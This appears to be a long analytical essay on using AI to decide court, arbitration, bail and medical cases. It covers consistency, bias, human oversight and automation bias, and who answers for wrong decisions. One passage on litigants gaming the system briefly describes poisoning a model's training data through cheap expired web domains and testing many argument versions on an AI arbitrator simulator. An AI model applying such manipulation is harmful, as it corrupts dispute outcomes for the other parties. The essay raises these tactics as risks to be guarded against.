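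A court using such a model would therefore decide how much fairness matters when it wrote the instructions. That could be an improvement, because everyone could read the instructions and argue about them. But the same instruction would apply to thousands of cases, and equity exists to deal with cases that the writers of a rule did not foresee. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may balance the two better.

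Models also have some human biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They showed a stronger "virtuous victim effect" than people do, which means they tended to rate someone's character more highly because that person had been wronged. Impressive credentials affected their judgments much less. A model that ignores a defendant's remorse might still judge the victim too generously.

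### Predicting who will miss court

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm predates today's language models. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York, where judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, which made their aim unusually easy to compare with a prediction.

The researchers dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges, to whom the courts had assigned cases at random. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 135 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 800, and 112 of them miss court. Jailing 100 more people has therefore prevented about 23 missed appearances.

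Suppose the algorithm picks the 100 riskiest people among the 900 whom the lenient judge released. Their outcomes are known because they all went free. If 50 of them missed court, the algorithm would have prevented 50 missed appearances by jailing as many people as the strict judge did. (These numbers are invented.) The method doesn't work for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers had to try different assumptions about them.

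*Man and Machine*, a review of this research (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that the algorithm could have cut "crime", which mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, judges could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in "crime". Racial disparities would have shrunk too. These results come from simulations, and no court has tried the algorithm.

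The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. They released people with a 75% risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk defendants accused of minor offenses tended to go free. Even a program trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did. It had learned their usual decisions without their variations from case to case, which is good evidence for the argument about noise.

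Later studies make it harder to generalize from New York. Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether replacing every decision would do so depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

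Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, did worse than judges. American courts use this tool, which adds up points for nine factors. Following its recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than judges' decisions did. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that always following a sentencing tool in Virginia would have shortened sentences and slightly increased reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues tried to avoid.

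Most courts that use risk scores have simple tools like these. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real use of more advanced machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board. The simple tools are only moderately accurate. Given one defendant who will fail and one who won't, the six pretrial tools in one review score the first higher between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So an algorithm can probably predict missed court dates better than many judges, but the one a particular court uses may not.

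### The AI arbitrator

Volokh suggested starting with private arbitration, in which someone other than a court settles a dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large nonprofit that runs arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. This excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction arbitration decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*.

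The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes how a case proceeds:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides comment on it.
3. The AI prepares a summary of the key issues, which a human arbitrator edits. It then analyzes each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
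4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it.

Despite its name, the AI arbitrator is an adviser. Both sides have to opt in, and a person makes the decision. The first two steps may be the best part, because people often feel that a judge misunderstood their case, and here they can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the result. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so only the human arbitrator can catch the AI's mistakes there.

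The American Arbitration Association (AAA) reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. The figures also don't measure the quality of the awards. It would help to know how often arbitrators change the AI's draft and how often independent experts agree with the final award.

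In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren say that their competing system, Arbitrus, automates the whole dispute, performs as well as human arbitrators and charges a flat $10,000 instead of about $100,000. They are selling the product, so their word isn't enough to establish how well it performs.

Arbitrators who use AI on their own initiative may also rely on it too much. A Canadian court set aside an award for this reason. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious errors.

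### China and Estonia

Accounts of AI judges often mention China and Estonia. In Chinese courts, a judge still signs what the Phoenix platform drafts, so officially the platform is an adviser too. The figures Stern cites measure how much work it does and how fast, so they wouldn't show whether the judgments had become worse. Researchers have also built programs that accurately predict how Chinese judges will rule in lawsuits over private loans, but these programs don't decide cases.

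Estonia does not have a "robot judge" for small claims. The story spread after a 2019 article in Wired magazine, and in 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice denied that it was developing AI to replace judges.

### The same case twice

An AI judge should give the same answer each time it gets the same case. Older models often failed at this. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to choose the winner in legal disputes, with randomness set as low as possible. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

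GPT-5's 200 identical successes are a big improvement, and the result held when Posner and Saran reworded the instructions. But questions with clear answers are the easiest to answer consistently, so we would expect less consistent answers in close cases. For example, one federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Other researchers have found that small changes in wording can change a model's answer to legal questions like this.

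A court could use this weakness by running each case through the model 25 times. If the model finds for the same side every time, the case is probably clear to the model, though GPT-4.1 shows that a consistent answer can still be wrong. If it splits 13 to 12, the case is one for a human judge. That would fit Posner's view that in a close call a human should flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

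A model's consistency also doesn't help if courts use different models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems advised people whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and they could compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving advice, not judging cases, but the gap was as wide as the one between the asylum judges. In arbitration, a company that writes the contract could look for an arbitration provider whose model tends to favor such companies.

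### Litigants who try to game the system

Posner and Saran used fixed briefs in both of their experiments, so nobody was trying to fool the model. Real litigants would try, and they could even tamper with the model's training data. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* quotes a speaker who cited research suggesting that $60 spent on expired web domains could be enough to plant false material there. A tenant suing over a deposit is unlikely to plan that far ahead, but an insurer with thousands of similar cases might have more reason to.

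A simpler method is to practice on the AI. The American Arbitration Association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which runs on the AI arbitrator and lets lawyers see how an arbitrator might analyze their case before they file it. This is useful and may persuade people with weak cases to settle. But a lawyer could presumably also try a dozen versions of an argument and submit the one that does best. Lawyers have always tailored their arguments to the judge, but they could never test them on the judge first. The side that can afford more practice would have an advantage, unless the human arbitrator notices that an argument is weaker than the AI's analysis makes it look.

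### Has anything passed Volokh's test?

Nobody seems to have run Volokh's blind contest between AI and human judges. Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear, accurate and well written in every case, but they knew which ones were GPT-5's. The closest experiment is by Nyarko and colleagues (2025). When law professors compared answers to students' questions about contract law, they preferred a language model's answers to those of other professors, though answering students is easier than deciding an appeal.

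Still, a current model would probably pass the part of the test that covers written appeals. GPT-5 applied the law more reliably than the judges did, and newer models have since replaced it. A panel that values strict application of the law would have little reason to prefer the average judge to a current model, though a panel that agrees with Posner about experience might prefer the judge.

These results don't cover finding facts, for which Volokh has a separate contest. The two experiments supplied the facts, and the AI arbitrator avoids disputes that depend on witnesses. If a tenant says she left the apartment clean and the landlord says she didn't, these results don't show whether AI would decide whom to believe better than a judge would.

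## Whether human overseers correct AI's mistakes

The physicians who review Doctronic's renewals in Utah and the arbitrators who edit the AI arbitrator's drafts are both supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers have measured how well doctors, radiologists and judges do this kind of work.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly can't correct algorithms' mistakes. He collected 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others emphasize that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight by someone who can overrule the algorithm, understands it, and considers everything else relevant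 to the case.

Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can satisfy the first by having an official sign off on the algorithm's decisions. The second helps only if officials overrule the algorithm in the right cases, and in most of the studies he reviews, they are bad at choosing which ones. None of the policies in the third group defines "meaningful", and the usual remedies can make oversight worse. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's advice made people more likely to trust it when it was wrong.

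He also thinks the job of overseeing an algorithm is unreasonable. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do. The agency then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves.

If oversight doesn't work, requiring it may do harm, because it reassures people about systems they would otherwise reject. Green's main example is the Loomis case, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court answered its own doubts about the COMPAS risk score by pointing to judges' discretion and to the fact that the score hadn't changed the sentence. Green points out that a risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change a sentence. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough, and whether any algorithm should affect a sentence.

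Green wants to replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report showing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm is reliable. If people will oversee the algorithm, the report must include evidence that they can, and that decisions improve as a result. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the report. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most of the deciding when a decision needs little discretion, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. He would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion to people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

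One reply is that approving a program doesn't help the people it makes mistakes about. Catherine Taylor lost her chance of housing assistance over a mistaken background check, and the same thing could have happened with a program that had passed every test. She needed somebody to look at her file. Green doesn't want to abolish that kind of review, but his proposal is mainly about whether to adopt an algorithm at all. Woods would presumably add that a long approval process can also harm people, if officials make worse decisions in the meantime than they would with the algorithm's help.

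The other reply is that the evidence has changed. Green wrote before language models were widely used, and many of his studies tested members of the public on simple prediction tasks.

### Doctors who work with language models

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people working with AI did moderately better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.23). Teams tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. AI now does better than doctors on many written cases, so this pattern suggests that adding a doctor will often lower the AI's score on such cases.

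The newest large trial mostly fits that pattern. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) now includes an April 2026 experiment on 101 American doctors in general fields such as family medicine. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions, and the scoring penalized dangerous mistakes more than trivial ones.

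The doctors did better with AI than without it, but worse than many AI systems did alone. When they consulted GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. The doctors therefore knew things that GPT-5.4 had missed, but they ignored too much of its advice. The gap in scores may be somewhat exaggerated, because many omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which the doctors may not have thought they were supposed to write down.

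A more structured way for doctors and AI to work together seems to help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 with 70 doctors. It analyzes a case, compares its analysis with the doctor's, lists where they disagree, and criticizes each diagnosis. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors the ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. Both trials used the same cases and scoring scheme.

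| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (averages) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

The ordinary chatbot made almost no difference to doctors' scores in the earlier trial, while the structured version raised them by 7 to 10 points in the later one. The new design may not explain the whole improvement, because about 39% of doctors in the later trial already used AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. Even with the structured version, doctors did not outscore the AI.

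These experiments measure how well doctors use advice, not how well they check a decision the AI has already made. They also use written cases. In real consultations, AI may influence doctors less than either its supporters or its critics expect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed some patients before they saw a specialist. The specialists' notes on those patients were indistinguishable from their notes on other patients in diagnosis, tests and treatment. This is evidence that the specialists weren't copying the AI, but it also means the AI did not detectably change their decisions.

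### Radiologists who work with AI

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard reading or to one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read each of those with the highest scores, and one read each of the others.

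With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms rose only from 1.4% to 1.5%. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous. The results, published in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI group is unlikely to have done much worse.

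MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as radiologists without it, in half the time or a little more. It doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group had the AI decide alone. A health service choosing between AI with radiologists and AI alone would need a different trial.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Dane County, Wisconsin, roughly followed Green's recommendation by testing a tool in its own court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 first arrests there. The judge chose between releasing people on a signature and requiring cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool.

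The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases when its recommendation was hidden and 75.5% when it was shown, so the recommendation seems to have changed only about one decision in 18. It had no significant effect on how often the judge made mistakes, such as requiring cash from someone who would have come back to court anyway. These are interim results, but the estimates are fairly precise. Replacing the judge with a language model would have led to more mistakes, though models have improved a lot since 2024.

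In Dane County, the person was better than the tool, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that the algorithm did better than most bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A judge may overrule the algorithm simply to release more people, so they separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides led to two more such cases.

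On average, the judges' overrides led to about 24 more such failures per 1,000 people released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

Skilled and less skilled judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what the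 defendant could afford. The skilled judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This supports Green's view that most overrides do harm, but it doesn't support the idea that people in general can't oversee algorithms. It also creates a problem for a right to a human decision, because a defendant in that city who asked for a judge to review the algorithm's advice would have had about a one in ten chance of getting one whose overrides improved on it.

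Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a court where only some cases came with an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient. Albright suggests that the recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, which fits Crootof's point that judges may agree with a program to protect themselves. Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before facing reelection. Afterwards the judges returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

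Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw a more reassuring conclusion from this research. They find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool faded over time. This is a good reply to people who fear that judges will approve whatever the computer recommends, but a weaker one to Green, who already accepted that judges often depart from algorithms and objected to how they do it. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Unlike a risk score, a language model's draft judgment also includes reasons, which could make it harder to resist, but none of these court studies tested that.

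### Why overseers miss mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is easiest to see when researchers plant mistakes in that output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists thought was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

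The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right rating. The last column uses the earlier formula to show the AI error rate above which they would have been right more often than if they had accepted every suggestion.

| Experience | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | A check helps if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
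| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Even the most experienced radiologists in the experiment missed more than half of the AI's mistakes and rejected nearly a fifth of its correct suggestions, which shows that one person can trust an AI both too much and too little. Their checking would have been worthwhile only if the AI had been too inaccurate for any hospital to buy. Real oversight is probably better than this, because the radiologists were choosing among the categories of a standard scale, and confusing two neighboring categories is often less serious than missing a cancer.

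Other experiments have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved diagnoses, while wrong advice made them significantly worse than no advice. People also defer more when the advice is harder to check. This is worrying because Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* that doctors' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, but the accuracy of an AI system called PULSE did not. Doctors would therefore rely on PULSE most for rare diseases, where they are least able to notice its mistakes.

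Some mistakes are also hard to see because they are omissions. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four medical AI tools, and found that more than 80% of their potentially severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a vital test. A doctor who only checks what an AI's plan includes will not notice what it leaves out. To catch an omission, the doctor has to think about what the plan should contain, which is most of the work of writing one.

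That kind of checking takes time, and saving time is usually why an institution bought the AI. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that an organization with enough staff to review every decision until they could defend it as their own wouldn't need automation, because the staff could make the decisions themselves. The doctors in the Cigna lawsuit are an extreme case, if the allegations are true. Clyde's argument is less convincing when overseers review only some of the cases, as in triage, or when the AI speeds up each review without making it superficial. MASAI suggests that both are possible.

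An overseer who has only the information the AI had can also add little. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. The skilled bail judges likewise did better because they made good use of facts the algorithm lacked.

Finally, overseers may lose the skill they need. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI, before and after their four Polish clinics began using AI to find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

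If routine AI use caused this decline, about six in every 100 patients left with a growth that their doctor would previously have found. But the researchers didn't assign AI at random, and the clinics did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even when they used AI in that period, they found growths in only about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found without it before, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. The study is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how much skill they lose from using AI.

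### Designs that make oversight work better

Green thinks better design can help but doubts it can fully solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations are unreliable. He is more hopeful about having people make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's, an approach that has improved results in some experiments.

Everett and colleagues had some doctors diagnose a patient before seeing the AI's analysis, while others saw the AI's analysis first. The two groups' overall scores were about the same, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored almost nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

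One reason may be that the AI was copying the doctors. When a doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's second opinion therefore wasn't independent, and a hospital would do better to hide the doctor's and the AI's answers from each other until both have finished.

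In the same trial, when doctors assessed a case first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This workflow is well worth having because it improves about four decisions for every one it makes worse, but the patients in those 12 cases would have been better off if their doctor had not consulted the AI.

MASAI used radiologists' time more selectively by having a second radiologist read only the mammograms that the AI rated riskiest. A court could likewise give judges more time for cases where an AI system's answer changes between repeated runs.

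Overseers can also do well when they have information of their own. The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff, who could also read the report itself and the family's records, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Green mentions this as an exception to the general pattern. The exception is useful because the staff were doing their normal work and nobody had told them which scores were wrong.

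Courts and hospitals could also find out which overseers are good at the job. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the facts that skilled judges use, and limiting the discretion of those who can't improve. Many judges would see such limits as a threat to their independence. More mildly, a court could privately show each judge how the people they released against the algorithm's advice had behaved. It would have to estimate how those they detained against its advice would have behaved. Hospitals could test overseers more easily, by adding a few known mistakes to the AI's output and seeing who catches them before they can affect a patient.

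The overseer could also be another AI. Wu and colleagues had models review each other's treatment plans and found that this reduced potential harm when the final reviewer was a strong model. Combining models from different companies worked better than having one model review its own work, probably because different models make different mistakes. An AI reviewer can also read every case in full without getting tired. If AI reviewers turn out to catch more errors than people do, supporters of augmentation will have to defend the human overseer on other grounds, such as the answerability that Tasioulas values.

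## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose an insurer stops paying for an 80-year-old woman's nursing care although she still can't stand up without help, and a court sends a man to prison for six years when the right sentence was three. The woman and the man will both want to know why the mistake happened, who can correct it, who will compensate them, and whether anyone will be punished.

### When a person makes the mistake

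If a physician at the insurance company refused the care, that physician can explain why and change the decision after reading better notes. An appeal can also reverse it. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Aetna v. Davila* (2004), patients in most employer health plans can generally recover the cost of treatment that an insurer wrongly refused, but not damages for getting sicker without it.

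The judge has to give reasons for the six-year sentence, and a higher court can order a new one. But the man will probably get no money for the extra years, because laws on wrongful imprisonment generally compensate only the innocent, and he did commit the crime. He can't sue the judge either. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an Indiana judge was immune from a lawsuit by a woman whose sterilization he had approved when she was 15. The judge had granted her mother's request without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl, who thought she was having her appendix out.

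Disciplinary bodies offer litigants little more. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct (2026) dismissed a complaint against a judge in March, explaining that it can't overturn rulings and can act only on clear and convincing evidence of misconduct.

Doctors who treat patients are easier to sue, but few of the patients they injure sue them. Harvard researchers who studied New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. AI decisions should therefore be compared with a system in which most mistakes already go uncompensated and unpunished.

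### The responsibility gap

Now suppose AI makes both decisions. If a clerk gave it the wrong file, or a manager ignored warnings about it, that person is at fault. It is harder to say who is at fault when everyone was careful. The company tested the program, the woman's file was complete, and the program still got her case wrong in a way nobody could have predicted.

We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers and operators of a machine that learns may be unable to do either, so the philosopher Andreas Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them. In 2004 he called this problem a responsibility gap. He thought we could either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machines do.

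Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commander sent it out but didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths. The same reasoning would count against using an AI judge if its designers and the court's administrators had all done their jobs properly.

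In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) agree that a machine can't be responsible. They think responsibility requires the ability to make decisions and an awareness that those decisions are one's own. They add that punishing an AI system would send no message to society, because nobody would see the harm as the system's fault. In their view, the people who design, sell and use AI remain responsible for it and must keep enough control over it to manage the risks. They therefore oppose fully automated medicine.

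Being unable to predict a particular mistake is also a weaker excuse than Matthias suggests. If tests show that a program wrongly refuses 2% of patients, an insurer that uses it on 10,000 patients can expect to wrongly refuse about 200 of them. It doesn't know which ones, but it has decided to use the program anyway.

Tasioulas holds that responsibility for adopting a system still differs in kind from a judge's responsibility for a particular case. Suppose a regulator asks the insurer why it uses a program that wrongly refuses 2% of patients, and the insurer replies that its physicians wrongly refused 4%. That is a good answer to the regulator, but the woman wants to know why anyone thought she was fit to go home, and nobody thought so. If a human judge imposed the six-year sentence, however, the judge did think the man deserved it and can be asked to defend it.

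Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap, or that it would matter. Daniel Tigard argues in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that our ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Peter Königs (2022) questions whether a gap would be a problem. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with many other accidents. John Danaher (2022) sees an advantage in some gaps. When two patients need the last intensive care bed, whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and letting a machine choose could spare people that guilt. Susienka thinks that bearing this burden is part of what the doctor owes the patients.

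The comparison with accidents fits the refusal of care better than the prison sentence. A careful insurer's rare mistake is a bit like a rare side effect of a good drug. But a state imprisons people on purpose, and its guards will keep this man locked up for three years too long, so it would be strange for the state to tell him that nobody was responsible.

### Paying without blame

A legislature could leave this dispute unsettled and still make sure victims get paid. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product does even if the company was careful, much as the owner of a tiger pays if it escapes and hurts someone. The woman wouldn't have to find out which engineer did what.

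The European Union's new product liability directive, which takes effect in December 2026, applies this approach to software. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, which may be difficult if the program makes fewer mistakes than physicians do. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury and damage to property, so three extra years in prison wouldn't count by themselves.

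A compensation fund could avoid arguments about defects. The United States taxes vaccines at 75 cents for each disease they prevent, and uses the money to compensate people with certain injuries, whether or not anyone was negligent. Insurers could pay a similar charge on automated decisions. If a program wrongly refuses 20 of every 1,000 requests, and the average harm is $30,000, a charge of $600 per request would cover the harm. An insurer that halved its wrongful refusals would pay $300 per request, giving it a reason to improve the program. Utah's requirement that companies insure their prescribing AI gives them a similar reason. But any such scheme depends on somebody noticing the wrongful refusals, and most patients never appeal.

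Another proposal is to name a responsible person in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest that someone of high rank could agree to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without having caused it. A chief judge could do the same for a court's AI sentences. She would then have a strong reason to test the system well. But if a man sentenced to six years asked why, she could only explain why the court uses the system. To give him a better answer, she would have to study his case herself, which is much of a judge's work.

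Measures to prevent further harm could also replace punishment. Verdicchio and Perin compare AI to an offender who is dangerous but not responsible, such as someone with a severe mental illness. The authorities could suspend, reprogram or ban a harmful system without blaming it. This may protect people better than disciplining one physician, since withdrawing the program changes every later decision.

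### The moral crumple zone

If AI only advises, there is always a person to blame, whether or not that person could have prevented the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

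One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light only showed whether the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame still went to the operators.

Blame is harder to assign for the Arizona crash that ended Uber's self-driving tests there. The car failed to recognize that a woman pushing a bicycle across the road was a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed her job around watching a machine that nearly always worked, and people are bad at that.

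An insurer's physician who has two minutes to check each refusal is in much the same position. Her signature makes her formally responsible for mistakes she had little chance of catching, given how often overseers miss them.

### The doctor's double bind

A doctor who uses AI seems to risk being sued for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen (2019) worked out how American malpractice law would probably treat each possibility. Courts generally ask whether the doctor gave the standard treatment, meaning the care a competent doctor would have given. The table covers cases in which the patient is harmed.

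| AI's advice | What the doctor does | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, right for this patient | Rejects it | Probably |
| Standard treatment, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Probably not |
| Unusual treatment, right for this patient | Rejects it | Probably not |
| Unusual treatment, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Probably |

On this analysis, doctors can escape the double bind by always giving the standard treatment, which is safe for them but ignores the AI's advice whenever a patient needs something unusual. However, Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau (2019) argue that once AI clearly outperforms doctors, following its advice could become the standard. A doctor who rejected an unusual but correct recommendation would then be liable too.

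Jurors may not apply the law this neatly. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When AI had recommended unusual care, they showed no similar leniency toward a doctor who rejected the advice.

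Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient who sued.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but its alarms are often false | 49% | 73% |

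Jurors therefore judge a radiologist much more harshly for wrongly overruling AI than for making the same mistake alone. The AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. A radiologist who knows this might order another scan whenever the AI raises an alarm, even if she is confident the alarm is false. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong helped the radiologist a lot in the brain bleed case. However, these participants read short accounts of the cases and gave their own opinions, while real jurors hear from experts and have to persuade one another.

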